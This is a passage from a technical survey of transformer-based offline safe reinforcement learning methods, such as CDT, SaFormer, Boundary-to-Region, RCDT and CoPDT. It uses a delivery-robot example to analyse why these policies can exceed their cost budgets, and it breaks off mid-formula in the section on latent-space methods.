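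1. The operator chooses a target return, which becomes the first return-to-go.
2. The network predicts an action from the target and the current state, and the robot executes it.
3. The program subtracts the reward just received from the return-to-go, appends the new state, and goes back to the second step.

The same trained model can therefore reproduce poor or excellent recorded behavior, depending on the target return. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Atari games and simulated robots, the achieved return rose with the target, and it matched the target almost exactly in Pong and two of the robot tasks.

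Earlier researchers had also trained policies on a desired return, calling this "upside-down reinforcement learning". Chen and colleagues added the long history. When they gave the network only the current step, its Pong score fell from 106 to 2.5, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. They suggest that the history helps the network identify which of the many recorded policies to imitate.

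Much of the method's success looks like selective imitation. In one test, an agent had to pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third, and the training data were 1,000 episodes of random actions. The Decision Transformer opened the door in 71.8% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for random actions and 13.1% for conservative Q-learning, a standard offline method. But a network that imitated only the successful episodes did almost as well, at 69.9%. The Decision Transformer had a clearer advantage in four Atari games with little data, beating a network that imitated only the best tenth of the data in all four.

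### Adding the remaining budget

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) added a fourth token to each step, the *cost-to-go* $C_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T}c_{t'}$, which is the total cost from step $t$ to the end of the episode. If the fast trip in the recorded morning ended in a collision, the costs-to-go are 4, 0 and 0. At run time, the first cost-to-go is the budget.

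The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) also differs from its predecessor in its output. Instead of a single action, it predicts the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution and draws the action from it. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)\;-\;\lambda_H\,H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o_t)\big)\big],$$

where $o_t$ stands for all the tokens the network can see and θ for its weights. The first term is small when the recorded action is likely under the predicted distribution. $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, and $\lambda_H$ is a fixed weight that has nothing to do with a Lagrange multiplier. The entropy term discourages the network from becoming too certain about the exact actions in its data.

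Liu and colleagues use a small example to explain why random actions could be safer. Three actions have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the third, which never occurs in the data, has a cost of 10. A policy that extrapolates from the other two may predict that the third has the highest reward and no cost. If the policy always picks the action it rates best, its expected cost is 10. If it picks each action with probability proportional to its reward, its expected cost is 5. That is still high, and the argument works only if the random choice often lands on familiar actions, so Liu and colleagues present it as a conjecture about why the Gaussian output helped in their experiments.

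To illustrate the run-time loop, suppose one episode is a day of eight deliveries. At 0.5 per delivery, the budget for the day is 4, and the best expected return within it is 8 × 7 = 56. The operator enters both totals in the morning.

| Delivery | Return-to-go | Cost-to-go | Route taken | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 4 | slow | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 4 | fast, with a collision | 10 | 4 |
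| 3 | 40 | 0 | slow | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 34 | 0 | | | |

The loop works only if the robot detects its own collisions and records their cost immediately, a requirement that Liu and colleagues list among CDT's limitations. A second collision would make the cost-to-go negative, and no recorded episode contains a negative cost-to-go.

By the fourth delivery, the two targets conflict. Five slow trips would earn only 30, so the robot must risk a fast one to reach a return of 34. The network has only learned which actions tend to accompany each combination of tokens, so the training objective gives the cost-to-go no priority over the return-to-go.

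CDT's remedy is to add training episodes with impossible targets and show the network what to do about them. The procedure, called *relabeling*, repeats four steps:

1. Draw a cost at random from the range in the data, for example 10.
2. Draw a return higher than that of any recorded episode with this cost, for example 95.
3. Find the recorded episode with the highest return whose cost is no higher than the one drawn. Suppose it earned 80 at a cost of 8.
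4. Copy this episode with its states and actions unchanged, but add 15 to every return-to-go and 2 to every cost-to-go, so that the copy starts with the targets 95 and 10.

The network learns from such copies to fall short on return when it can't meet both targets. The procedure assumes that a policy can reliably repeat the best recorded episode. The delivery robot's data would violate this assumption, since half of its fast trips avoid a collision by luck. Liu and colleagues tested two precautions against misleading episodes, after falsely labeling up to 2% of the high-cost episodes as low-cost and high-reward. Choosing the episode to copy from those near the best one kept the average cost within the budget at every percentage of false labels. Filtering out isolated episodes worked up to 1.5%, but at 2% the cost was 1.32 times the budget.

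### CDT's original results

The 2023 experiments used five simulated tasks in which a car, a drone or a four-legged "ant" moved either between two boundaries under a speed limit or in a circle that extended beyond the permitted area. Each result below is an average over three training runs with 20 test episodes each. Returns are scaled so that 100 is the highest return in the recorded data, and costs are scaled so that 1 equals the budget, which was 10.

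| Method | Average return | Average cost | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Imitating only safe episodes | 71.0 | 0.39 | 5 of 5 |
| Decision Transformer with a plain cost token | 86.4 | 4.42 | 0 of 5 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 79.5 | 2.67 | 0 of 5 |
| CDT without relabeling | 85.0 | 1.54 | 0 of 5 |
| CDT without the entropy term | 82.5 | 0.74 | 4 of 5 |
| CDT with a single predicted action | 86.0 | 4.55 | 1 of 5 |

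BCQ-Lagrangian combines an offline Q-learning method with the PID-controlled multiplier of Stooke and colleagues. It exceeded the budget in every task, which Liu and colleagues attribute to errors in its cost estimates. CDT doesn't need these estimates because it takes the cost of each recorded episode directly from the data.

But the cost token alone was not enough. The Decision Transformer with a plain token also exceeded the budget in every task, though its average is so high mainly because of the running-car task, where the cost was almost 12 times the budget. Removing relabeling raised the cost to between 1.35 and 1.89 in all five tasks. Replacing the Gaussian output with a single action caused one extreme failure, again with the running car, and costs of 1.0 to 1.4 elsewhere. The entropy term made little difference.

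Imitating only the safe episodes was a strong alternative to CDT. It used less of the budget and needed no run-time targets, but its return was lower in every task. The gap was largest for the running drone, where its return was 33 and CDT's was 64. All these costs are averages, so individual episodes may have gone over the budget.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues changed only the budget, keeping the weights and target return fixed. They compared CDT with a simpler imitator that received the current state and a target total cost. Within the range of costs in the training data, CDT's actual cost rose with the budget and stayed below it. When the budget exceeded the highest recorded cost, CDT's return and cost leveled off, while the simpler imitator became much more dangerous in one task and lost return in the others. Leveling off is desirable in an imitator because the data contain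 no examples of how to use the extra budget.

They also fixed the budget and raised the target return. With relabeling, the cost stayed within the budget even for very high targets. Without it, the cost rose until it exceeded the budget, so an operator could have made the robot unsafe just by setting a higher target return.

### Where the recorded episodes came from

The training data in these experiments came from a Lagrangian learner. Liu and colleagues ran PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier in each task, gradually raised its budget from 5 or 10 to 80, and saved every episode. They then removed some episodes where returns and costs were densely clustered, so that the data covered a wide range of both. CDT itself solves no constrained optimization problem and causes no accidents during training, but the online learner that generated its data had already solved such a problem and caused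 accidents in the process.

The results therefore show that a transformer can condense a constrained learner's whole training history into one adjustable policy. They are weaker evidence that this approach works with ordinary logs. If a warehouse's robots have always driven in the same cautious way, its logs contain no examples of the driving a larger budget would allow. If the robots have always hurried, the logs contain few examples of careful driving.

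The field's standard test data also come from running several safe reinforcement learning algorithms with different budgets. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) published these data, more than 75,000 episodes from 38 tasks, in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Even on these data, CDT sometimes exceeds its budget. In the 2026 comparison in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, its cost was about 1.6 times the budget in two simulated tasks where a robot had to press buttons. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, link such failures to data with few examples of low-cost behavior.

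### Checking actions before executing them

*SaFormer*, from the same year as CDT, takes the choice of a target return away from the operator and adds a check on each action. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SaFormer*, give the network both the original budget, which stays constant, and the cost-to-go. The difference between them is the cost incurred so far, which the network might otherwise lose track of once those steps drop out of its context. At each step, the policy works as follows:

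1. From the budget, the cost-to-go and the recent history, the network predicts a distribution over suitable returns-to-go and draws 128 of them.
2. For each one, it predicts an action distribution and draws one candidate action.
3. A second transformer, the critic, predicts the total cost that will follow each candidate.
4. The program discards every candidate whose predicted cost exceeds the cost-to-go and executes the remaining one with the highest return-to-go. If none remains, it draws new candidates.

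The critic learns from the recordings to predict the cost-to-go that followed each action. Its estimates therefore reflect the policies that produced the recordings, which may have ignored cost entirely. Unlike a shield, it doesn't check whether a safe continuation exists. Choosing the most ambitious of 128 candidates also favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates. If every candidate keeps failing, SaFormer has no fallback action comparable to braking.

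Zhang and colleagues avoided data from constrained learners because, they point out, recording such data requires a policy that is already safe. They took existing recordings of three simulated walking robots and afterwards calculated the cost as the total torque on the joints, a measure of motor wear. For each of nine datasets, they set four budgets, so that 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the recorded episodes had a cost no higher than the budget.

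SaFormer met 11 of the 12 budgets for the HalfCheetah robot, the result the paper's main text emphasizes. Some of these budgets were easy to meet. In one dataset, the strictest was only 1% below the cost of a Decision Transformer that ignored safety. Across all three robots, SaFormer met 26 of 36 budgets. It met all nine of the loosest but only four of the nine strictest, for which the data contained the fewest suitable episodes.

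The critic's check was responsible for most of this. With the three looser budgets, SaFormer met the budget in 22 of 27 cases with the critic and 5 without it. The critic also made the policy more cautious. On one HalfCheetah dataset, with a budget of 4,215, it lowered the cost from 4,305 to 4,204 and the return from about 11,400 to 9,100.

Predicting the return from the budget has remained useful. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to tasks with several budgets, using a separate network for each constraint and another to weight their predictions.

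### Conditioning on a rule about time

A cost-to-go cannot easily express a rule such as "if you exceed the speed limit, slow down again within five steps", because whether a step over the limit breaks the rule depends on the next five steps. *Temporal Logic Specification-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and Li, 2024) replaces the cost tokens with a measure of how well an episode satisfies such a rule.

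They write the rule in *signal temporal logic*, a relative of linear temporal logic for measured quantities. Every formula has a *robustness value*, which is positive if the episode satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. For "the speed is below 2", the value at one step is 2 minus the speed. "Always" takes the minimum of these values over the steps, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

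Suppose the robot's speeds are 1.5, 1.8, 2.3 and 1.9. Subtracting each from the limit of 2 gives 0.5, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1. The rule "always stay below 2" has a robustness of −0.3 because the third step violates it. The rule that allows five steps to slow down has a robustness of 0.1 because the robot slowed to 0.1 below the limit at the next step.

The transformer receives two such values at each step, along with the return-to-go. The *prefix* value covers the episode so far, and the *suffix* value covers the rest of it. In training, both come from the recording. At run time, the program can calculate the prefix from the states it has observed, but the suffix has to be set as a target, like the cost-to-go.

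This target can't be updated by subtracting each step's margin. If the smallest margin over the remaining steps should be 0.1 and the current step has a margin of 0.3, the later steps still need 0.1, not the −0.2 that subtraction gives. More complicated rules combine several minimums and maximums, so they have no simple update from one step to the next. Guo and colleagues therefore set the suffix in advance to the same small positive number at every step. They also tried a target that rises during the episode and targets copied from the average or the best of the safe recordings, but all of these led to more violations. The high targets conflicted with the target return, which rewards driving close to the boundary.

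The tests used nine combinations of robot and task. In Run, the robot had to stay between two boundaries and return to a permitted speed within five steps whenever it went too fast. In Circle, it had to leave the forbidden area within five steps of entering it. In Reach, it also had to visit two places in a given order. The table shows the share of episodes that satisfied the rule, averaged over the robots.

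| Source of episodes | Run | Circle | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | 20% | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| Imitating only episodes that satisfy the rule | 78% | 49% | 34% |
| CDT with costs adapted to the rule | 92% | 49% | not tested |
| Transformer with robustness values | 97% | 86% | 76% |

CDT earned about the same return in Run and slightly more in Circle. The researchers had given it a budget of zero and a cost of 1 whenever the robot had spent five consecutive steps in violation. They found no suitable cost for Reach, where the order of events matters. Removing either robustness token from their own transformer reduced both safety and return, and removing the suffix reduced safety more.

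The transformer's success rates are impressive given how few recorded episodes satisfied the rules, but the robot still breaks the Circle rule in one episode out of seven, which falls far short of a shield's guarantee. An operator can change the desired margin at run time but not the rule itself, despite the name "specification-conditioned". The network is trained on robustness values for one particular rule, so a different rule requires recomputing the values for all the recordings and retraining the network.

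In *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026) instead put the rule into a sequence model's training objective. They convert the rule to a finite automaton, approximate the automaton with a differentiable function, and penalize predicted behavior that violates the rule. In their navigation tasks, the method improved compliance while keeping returns competitive with those of the unmodified models.

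## Why a model can exceed the budget it is given, and the repairs

A sequence-model policy imitates recorded episodes that had the requested return and cost, so including a budget in its input does not guarantee that it will stay within that budget. In a random environment, its cost can far exceed the budget even with unlimited data and a perfect network.

### Imitating lucky episodes

Let $\pi_{\text{log}}(a\mid s)$ be the share of recorded visits to state $s$ in which the robot took action $a$. If the operator requests a return $R$ and a cost $C$, Bayes' rule gives the action probabilities of a perfectly trained model, as Bai and colleagues show:

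$$\pi(a\mid s,R,C)=\pi_{\text{log}}(a\mid s)\;\frac{P(R,C\mid s,a)}{P(R,C\mid s)} .$$

The numerator is the probability that an episode ends with exactly the requested return and cost after action $a$. The denominator is the same probability averaged over all recorded actions. The formula only compares actions with one another, so an action that rarely produces the requested result still gets a probability of 1 if no other action ever produces it.

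Suppose the delivery robot's log contains 400 fast trips, half of them with a collision, and 400 slow trips. The operator requests a return of 10 and a cost of 0. Half of the fast trips match this request and none of the slow ones do, so the probability of choosing the fast route is

$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1/2}{1/4}=1 .$$

The robot always takes the fast route, and its expected cost is 2. It imitates the 200 trips that went well by chance, but taking the same route doesn't guarantee the same outcome. A log of a million trips in the same proportions wouldn't change this.

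| Requested return | Requested cost | Matching trips | Resulting behavior | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 200 fast | always fast | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 200 fast | always fast | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 400 slow | always slow | 0 |
| none | 0 | 200 fast, 400 slow | fast in a third of deliveries | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.5 | none | undefined | unknown |

With a requested return of 10, the requested cost makes no difference. Leaving out the return lowers the expected cost, but it still exceeds a budget of 0.5 and depends on what share of the recorded trips were fast. If 90% had been fast, the robot would take the fast route 82% of the time. The request in the last row matches no trip, because its return of 7 and cost of 0.5 are the best policy's averages over many trips for a budget of 0.5.

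An operator could still get the best policy from this model by requesting a return of 10 in a random quarter of deliveries and 6 in the rest. But to choose the right fraction, the operator needs to know the fast route's true average cost, which the model doesn't provide.

The problem also arises with rewards alone. If a fast trip earned 10 half of the time and nothing otherwise, a model asked for 10 would always drive fast and earn 5 on average, less than the 6 it could earn on the slow route. The 2022 paper *When Does Return-Conditioned Supervised Learning Work for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* by Brandfonbrener and colleagues studies this case, and its guarantee requires an environment with almost no randomness.

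### What the coverage theorem proves

Bai and colleagues prove a similar theorem for models that take both a return and a cost. It assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent the ideal policy, and three further conditions:

- *Coverage.* From every starting state, the recorded policy achieves exactly the requested return and cost with probability at least α.
- *Near determinism.* Each action in each state has one standard outcome (a reward, a cost and a next state), and the actual outcome differs from it with probability at most ε.
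- *Consistency.* The targets shrink by the standard reward and cost at each step.

Let $F_R$ and $F_C$ be the requested return and cost, averaged over starting states, and let $J_R$ and $J_C$ be the averages that the policy actually achieves. For episodes of $H$ steps and some constant $M$, the theorem states that

$$F_R-J_R\le M\varepsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\Big)H^2,\qquad F_C-J_C\le M\varepsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\Big)H^2 .$$

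In a deterministic environment, ε is zero and the error disappears, because repeating the actions of a matching episode reproduces its result. Randomness causes errors in two ways. Something unusual may happen while the policy runs, with a probability of at most εH per episode, and this can change the return by about H. The matching episodes may also have got their results by luck, which the term 1/α accounts for. If flukes make up 1% of all episodes and only 2% of episodes match the request, as many as half of the matching episodes could be flukes.

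The second inequality limits how far the real cost can fall *below* the requested cost, but for safety an operator needs a limit on how far it can rise above the request. If the requested cost is 0, every policy satisfies the inequality, including one that always crashes, because $-J_C$ is never positive.

The appendix proves the theorem only for the return, guaranteeing that it won't fall far short of its target, and says that the proof for cost "proceeds analogously". The steps of the proof bound the size of the error in either direction, so the same bound, multiplied by the largest possible cost per step, should also limit $J_C-F_C$, the amount by which cost exceeds its target. That would be the safety guarantee, but the paper doesn't state it.

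Even this version of the bound would not be useful for the delivery robot. If we treat a delivery as one step, then H = 1, ε = 1/2 and α = 1/4. With M = 1, the bound is 12, three times the largest possible cost of 4. If only 1% of fast trips ended in a collision, the bound would be about 0.16, compared with a true expected cost of 0.04.

Long episodes make the conditions much stricter. With 100 steps and a coverage of 10%, unusual outcomes would have to occur less than once in 12,000 steps to keep the error below a tenth of the largest possible return. The theorem also requires exact matches, which have zero probability when rewards vary continuously, as they do in many robot tasks.

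Bai and colleagues use the theorem to explain why models fail when safe, high-return episodes are scarce. The theorem supports only part of that explanation, because low coverage matters in its formula only when the environment is also random. In practice, a network trained on few relevant examples can also fail in a deterministic environment, but the theorem doesn't cover such failures because it assumes unlimited data.

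### Return targets and cost budgets

It is good for a policy to earn more than the requested return or incur less than the budgeted cost, but a model trained to match both numbers treats either result as a deviation. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a false symmetry between the return, which is a flexible target, and the cost budget, which is a rigid boundary.

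One consequence is wasted data. With a budget of 10, every recorded episode with a cost of 10 or less shows acceptable behavior, but a model asked for a cost of 10 learns mostly from episodes with a cost of about 10. These may be rare, and a small error in imitating them can exceed the budget. Su and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified driving task that rewards speed but assigns a cost to speeds above 10. A model trained only on driving at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often went too fast, while one trained on a range of safe speeds stayed below 10.

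One precaution is to request a cost below the budget. Su and colleagues tried this with CDT. On one driving task, CDT's cost was 1.92 times the budget when they requested the full budget and still 1.85 times when they requested 70% of it. On three other tasks, where CDT had already met the budget, the lower request reduced the cost by 27% to 38%.

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Safe Policy Learning from Multi-task Data with Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer*, varied the requested return and the requested cost on a task in which a robot has to press buttons. As in the delivery example, CDT's cost changed considerably with the requested return but hardly at all with the requested cost. CDT's cost did follow the budget in Liu and colleagues' original tests, so the problem depends on the task and the data.

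### Boundary-to-Region: removing unsafe episodes

Su and colleagues' own method, Boundary-to-Region, changes the training data before an otherwise similar transformer learns from them:

1. Choose the budget κ and discard every recorded episode that cost more.
2. For each remaining episode, calculate the unspent budget, κ minus the episode's total cost, and add it to every cost-to-go.
3. Train the network to imitate the recorded actions, given the new labels.
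4. At run time, start with a cost-to-go of κ and subtract costs as they occur.

Suppose the budget is 10 and an episode has costs-to-go of 6, 6, 2 and 0. Adding the unspent budget of 4 to each gives new labels of 10, 10, 6 and 4. Every training episode now starts with the label 10, whether its total cost was 0 or 10, and the model learns from all of them. The cost-to-go label now shows the remaining budget. The operator still has to set a target return.

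Su and colleagues tested the method on the 38 standard tasks, with three budgets per task. In the table, returns are scaled so that 100 is the highest in the data, and a task counts as within budget if its ratio of cost to budget averages below 1 across the three budgets.

| Method | Tasks within budget | Return: Safety-Gymnasium | Return: Bullet-Safety-Gym | Return: MetaDrive (driving) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
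| CDT | 21 of 38 | 54 | 68 | 42 |
| Imitating only safe episodes | 31 of 38 | 34 | 52 | 18 |
| Boundary-to-Region | 35 of 38 | 42 | 62 | 72 |

The three failures occurred on tasks in which a car or a four-legged robot had to circle near a boundary, with costs between 1.4 and 2.1 times the budget. Su and colleagues attribute the failures to recordings in which high returns almost always came with high costs.

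Imitating the safe episodes was enough to meet the budget in 31 tasks, so the main benefit of the other changes was a higher return. But on the four button-pressing tasks, Boundary-to-Region stayed within budget with returns of only 19, 16, 4 and −1. CDT had returns between 13 and 53 but exceeded the budget in all four.

Averaging over budgets also hides some violations. One driving task counts among the 35 successes with an average ratio of 0.70, but in a separate breakdown its cost exceeded a budget of 20 by 8%.

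Removing the relabeling step raised the cost on nearly all of the nine tasks tested, without changing the return. Keeping the unsafe episodes also raised the cost. The form of relabeling mattered less. Su and colleagues tried spreading the unspent budget evenly over the episode, assigning it to random steps, and multiplying all the labels by a constant. Each version beat no relabeling, but adding the same amount to every label gave the best balance of return and cost.

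The method needs enough safe episodes to learn from. With a budget of 10 and only 5% of the safe episodes, its cost was about 2.4 times the budget on one circling task and 2.5 times on another. With all the safe episodes, its cost on the same tasks was 0.34 and 0.59 times the budget.

Boundary-to-Region doesn't solve the problem of luck. With a budget of 0.5, it would discard the delivery robot's 200 trips with a collision and keep the 200 lucky fast trips and the 400 slow ones. If asked for a return of 10, the robot would still always drive fast, at an expected cost of 2. The remaining data would no longer show that the fast route is dangerous.

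Su and colleagues give a safety theorem, but it assumes that the costs the model implicitly predicts are accurate and add up to less than the budget. The lucky trips violate this assumption because they make a route that costs 2 on average appear to cost 0. The theorem also claims that the cost will probably stay below the budget, but the proof only shows that it will probably stay below the budget plus half of a safety margin.

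The relabeling also removes much of the flexibility that made cost tokens attractive. When a model is trained for a budget of 10, every training episode starts with a cost-to-go of 10. A value of 20 never appears in the data, and a value of 5 appears only after half of the budget has been used. Changing the budget therefore means filtering, relabeling and training again.

To get around this, Su and colleagues made one copy of the data for each of several budgets and trained a single model on all of them. With budgets of 10, 20 and 40, an episode with a total cost of 6 appears three times, with labels starting at a different budget each time. On three tasks with these budgets, the combined model performed about as well as separate models trained for each budget. It met the budget in eight of the nine cases, and the separate model also exceeded the budget in the ninth. The tests didn't cover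 budgets other than the three used in training.

### RCDT: adding a cost penalty to imitation

Bai and colleagues keep CDT's tokens and change the training objective. For each recorded action $a$, their method, RCDT, minimizes

$$-\,W\log\pi(a)\;-\;\eta\,Q_r(a')\;+\;\lambda\,Q_c(a'),$$

where $a'$ is an action drawn from the current policy, which also sees the usual tokens. The first term is CDT's imitation objective multiplied by an episode weight $W$. The second rewards actions for which a critic predicts a high return, with a fixed weight η. The third penalizes actions for which another critic predicts a high cost, and a Lagrangian update adjusts its weight λ.

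The episode weight depends on the recorded return $R$ and cost $C$:

$$W=\frac{e^{uR}}{1+e^{v(C-c_{\text{ref}})}} .$$

The constants $u$ and $v$ determine how strongly return and cost affect the weight. The denominator is 2 for an episode whose cost equals the reference $c_{\text{ref}}$. It approaches 1 for episodes with much lower costs and becomes very large for those with much higher costs, so the policy learns little from the high-cost episodes.

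The cost penalty is the part that can correct for luck. The delivery robot's cost critic learns from all the fast trips, including those with collisions, so it assigns the fast route a cost of 2. But the update checks only the average predicted cost over the requests in the training data, not each request separately, and raises λ only while that average exceeds a reference level.

As a simplified example, suppose all episodes have a weight of 1, there is no return term, and the reference level is 0.5. For recorded trips with a return of 10, the objective is $-\log p+2\lambda p$, where $p$ is the probability of driving fast, and its minimum is at $p=1/(2\lambda)$. For trips with a return of 6, the best $p$ is 0. Each group makes up half of the recorded trips, so the average cost is $1/(2\lambda)$, and λ settles at 1, where this cost equals the reference level. A robot asked for a return of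 10 would then drive fast half of the time, with an expected cost of 1, which is half the cost without the penalty but twice the budget.

RCDT performed better than CDT in Bai and colleagues' tests, which used the same budgets as Su and colleagues' but left out the four button-pressing tasks. One RCDT policy per task served all three budgets. On average over the budgets, it met the constraint in 29 of 34 tasks, compared with 23 for CDT. Return improved most in the driving tasks, where the average rose from 40 to 69. Bai and colleagues didn't compare RCDT with Boundary-to-Region. In Su and colleagues' tests, Boundary-to-Region met the budget in 31 of the same 34 tasks, but with a separate model for each budget.

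Bai and colleagues set the reference level for λ to 10 in every experiment, while the test budgets ranged from 10 to 80. The penalty was therefore always meant to keep cost within the strictest budget. This may partly explain RCDT's safety, and it weakens the evidence that the policy can use a larger budget well.

It is also unclear how much the penalty contributes. Bai and colleagues tested removing it on three tasks in which robots had to keep to a speed limit. Without the penalty, the cost rose from 0.46 to 0.82 times the budget on one task and by less than 0.1 times the budget on the other two. But plain CDT already met the budget on all three, with costs between 0.03 and 0.30 times the budget, so these tests don't show that the penalty can make an unsafe policy safe.

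Tests with poorer data are more informative. When Bai and colleagues removed the 40% of episodes with the highest returns from a running task's dataset, CDT's cost rose to 1.64 times the budget, while RCDT's was 0.75 times the budget with the same return. RCDT differs from CDT in more than the penalty, so this comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

### Predicting the return target from the budget

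CDT can exceed its budget because the operator requests an unrealistic return. Xue and colleagues therefore have a second network choose the return target, as Ni and colleagues and the developers of SaFormer do. In Xue and colleagues' Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer (CoPDT), the choice also becomes more cautious as the budget runs out:

1. From the current state, the recent history and the cost-to-go, the network predicts a normal distribution of returns-to-go.
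2. The program draws a set of candidate returns from this distribution.
3. It sorts the candidates and picks the one at quantile $q$, so $q=0.9$ means a return higher than 90% of the candidates.
4. The policy receives this return-to-go with the cost-to-go and predicts an action.

The quantile starts at $q_{\text{start}}$ and falls to $q_{\text{end}}$ as the remaining budget shrinks:

$$q=q_{\text{end}}+(q_{\text{start}}-q_{\text{end}})\,\frac{\text{remaining budget}}{\text{initial budget}} .$$

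With values of 0.99 and 0.5, a robot that has spent half of its budget would use a quantile of 0.745. The paper's printed formula then takes the smaller of this value and $q_{\text{end}}$, which would keep the quantile at $q_{\text{end}}$ until the budget ran out. That contradicts the paper's explanation, so anyone implementing the method should probably take the larger value.

Xue and colleagues usually keep $q_{\text{start}}$ at 0.99 and adjust only $q_{\text{end}}$. They suggest lowering these values if the policy is unsafe. This requires no retraining, but someone must first discover that the policy is unsafe.

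On 26 tasks with budgets of 10, 20, 40 and 80, CoPDT kept its average cost within budget in 15 tasks and CDT in 7. Averaged over all tasks, CoPDT's cost was 1.11 times the budget and its return was 40, compared with 2.19 times the budget and a return of 56 for CDT. On the button-pressing task where the requested cost had not affected CDT's behavior, CoPDT met all ten budgets that Xue and colleagues tried.

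CoPDT can also learn tasks with different definitions of cost in a single model, which identifies the task from a recorded expert episode. One network encodes the episode's steps that have a cost and another encodes those that don't, because costly steps are rare and easy to overlook. The policy receives the average of all the encodings. One CoPDT model trained on all 26 tasks met the budget in 16 of them. A version of CDT that received short segments of expert episodes met it in only 7, but had a higher average return (58, compared with 38 for CoPDT).

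Predicting the return target doesn't remove the problem of luck either. In the delivery log, 600 trips had a cost of 0, and a third of them earned 10. With a perfect model of these returns, any quantile above two thirds gives a target of 10, so the robot always drives fast, while a lower quantile gives a target of 6, so it always drives slowly. Xue and colleagues start at the 0.99 quantile, which would make this robot drive fast, the dangerous choice.

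### Labels that average out luck

The lucky trips mislead the model because each trip is labeled with its own result. If each trip were instead labeled with its route's average result, every fast trip would have a return of 10 and a cost of 2, and every slow trip a return of 6 and a cost of 0. No trip would then match a request for a return of 10 and a cost of 0, so the operator could see that the request was unrealistic. The operator could get the best policy for a budget of 0.5 by requesting the fast route's average result in a random quarter of deliveries and the slow route's in the rest.

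*Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-based Constraints* (2025) moves toward average labels by relabeling recorded episodes with learned value functions. It does this mainly to help the model combine good parts of different episodes, which transformers that imitate whole episodes often fail to do. But average labels have to come from a critic, so they bring back the estimation errors that CDT avoids.

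## Safety information in a model's internal representation

A cost-to-go token gives a policy its remaining budget, but the policy also has to identify which situations and actions would use that budget up. Researchers often say that a network "represents" danger. They may mean that its internal state, the numbers it computes between input and output, carries information about danger, or that its actions depend on this information.

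If the delivery robot's network is trained only for reward, it still has to distinguish the two routes to steer. Anyone who knows the routes' collision rates could therefore work out the risk from the network's internal state, but the robot still always takes the fast route.

### Carrying information and acting on it

To support the first claim, researchers can train a small classifier to predict later collisions from the internal state and test it on new episodes. A high score shows that the information is recoverable from that state. A classifier trained on the raw camera image might do just as well, so researchers need to compare the two before attributing the result to the network.

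Supporting the second claim requires an intervention or a behavioral test. In an intervention, researchers keep the camera image fixed, change the model's internal state so that the classifier's output switches from safe to dangerous, and check whether the action changes. In a behavioral test, they change only the danger in the scene or only the written constraint, and again check the action. A behavioral test can show that actions depend on danger, but not which internal activity is responsible.

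Tabbara and colleagues report that written safety constraints can have little effect on the actions of vision-language-action models. Yet when they trained a separate safety critic on the internal state of one such model, π0.5, the resulting filter treated objects named in a constraint differently from other objects. This suggests that a constraint can be present in a model's internal state while having little effect on the robot's behavior.

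### Adding a danger estimate to the input

One way to make a policy use safety information is to compute it separately and add it to the input. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, do this during online training:

1. After each episode, label every state with the number of steps until the next unsafe state. If none followed, use a fixed maximum.
2. Train a network to predict a probability for each possible label from the state alone.
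3. Add these probabilities to the policy's input.

In principle, the policy could work out everything in the prediction from the state, but learning to do so from rare penalties is hard. In a small grid world, for example, an agent had to cross an island without stepping into water. Without help, it came to rate almost every move as bad and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start. When Mani and colleagues added the true distance to the nearest water, the same algorithm learned to reach the goal.

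With the learned prediction, constrained policy optimization (CPO) improved on all four main tasks. In a driving simulator, its success rate rose from 9% to 47%, while the total cost during training fell from 2,715 to 1,997. On a navigation task, the return rose from 6.3 to 11.6, but the average cost during training fell only from 1.61 to 1.49 per 100 steps, still above the budget, which corresponds to 1 per 100 steps.

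Adding the current policy's expected chance of failure didn't help, apparently because CPO's cost critic already estimates it. Safety predictions learned from many past policies worked best, and they also sped up learning on a second navigation task. Their main weakness is that they cover only a limited number of steps, so a long one-way track that ends in a hazard looks safe at its entrance.

These comparisons show that the extra input changes what an agent learns, but not that the finished policy relies on it. Researchers could test this directly by giving a trained policy a false prediction, such as "one step from danger" in an empty room, and checking whether its actions change.

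### Optimizing within a latent space

Another approach restricts the policy to actions that a network generates from a *latent space*, a space of short vectors that the network learns to associate with actions. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes one version, LSPC, which uses a conditional variational autoencoder. An encoder network compresses a recorded action and its state into a vector $z$, and a decoder network reconstructs the action from $z$ and the state. Training keeps the vectors close to a standard normal distribution, so decoding a random vector from that distribution produces an action like those in the data.

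To favor safe actions, LSPC multiplies the training loss for each recorded action by

$$e^{\lambda\,(V_c(s)-Q_c(s,a))},$$

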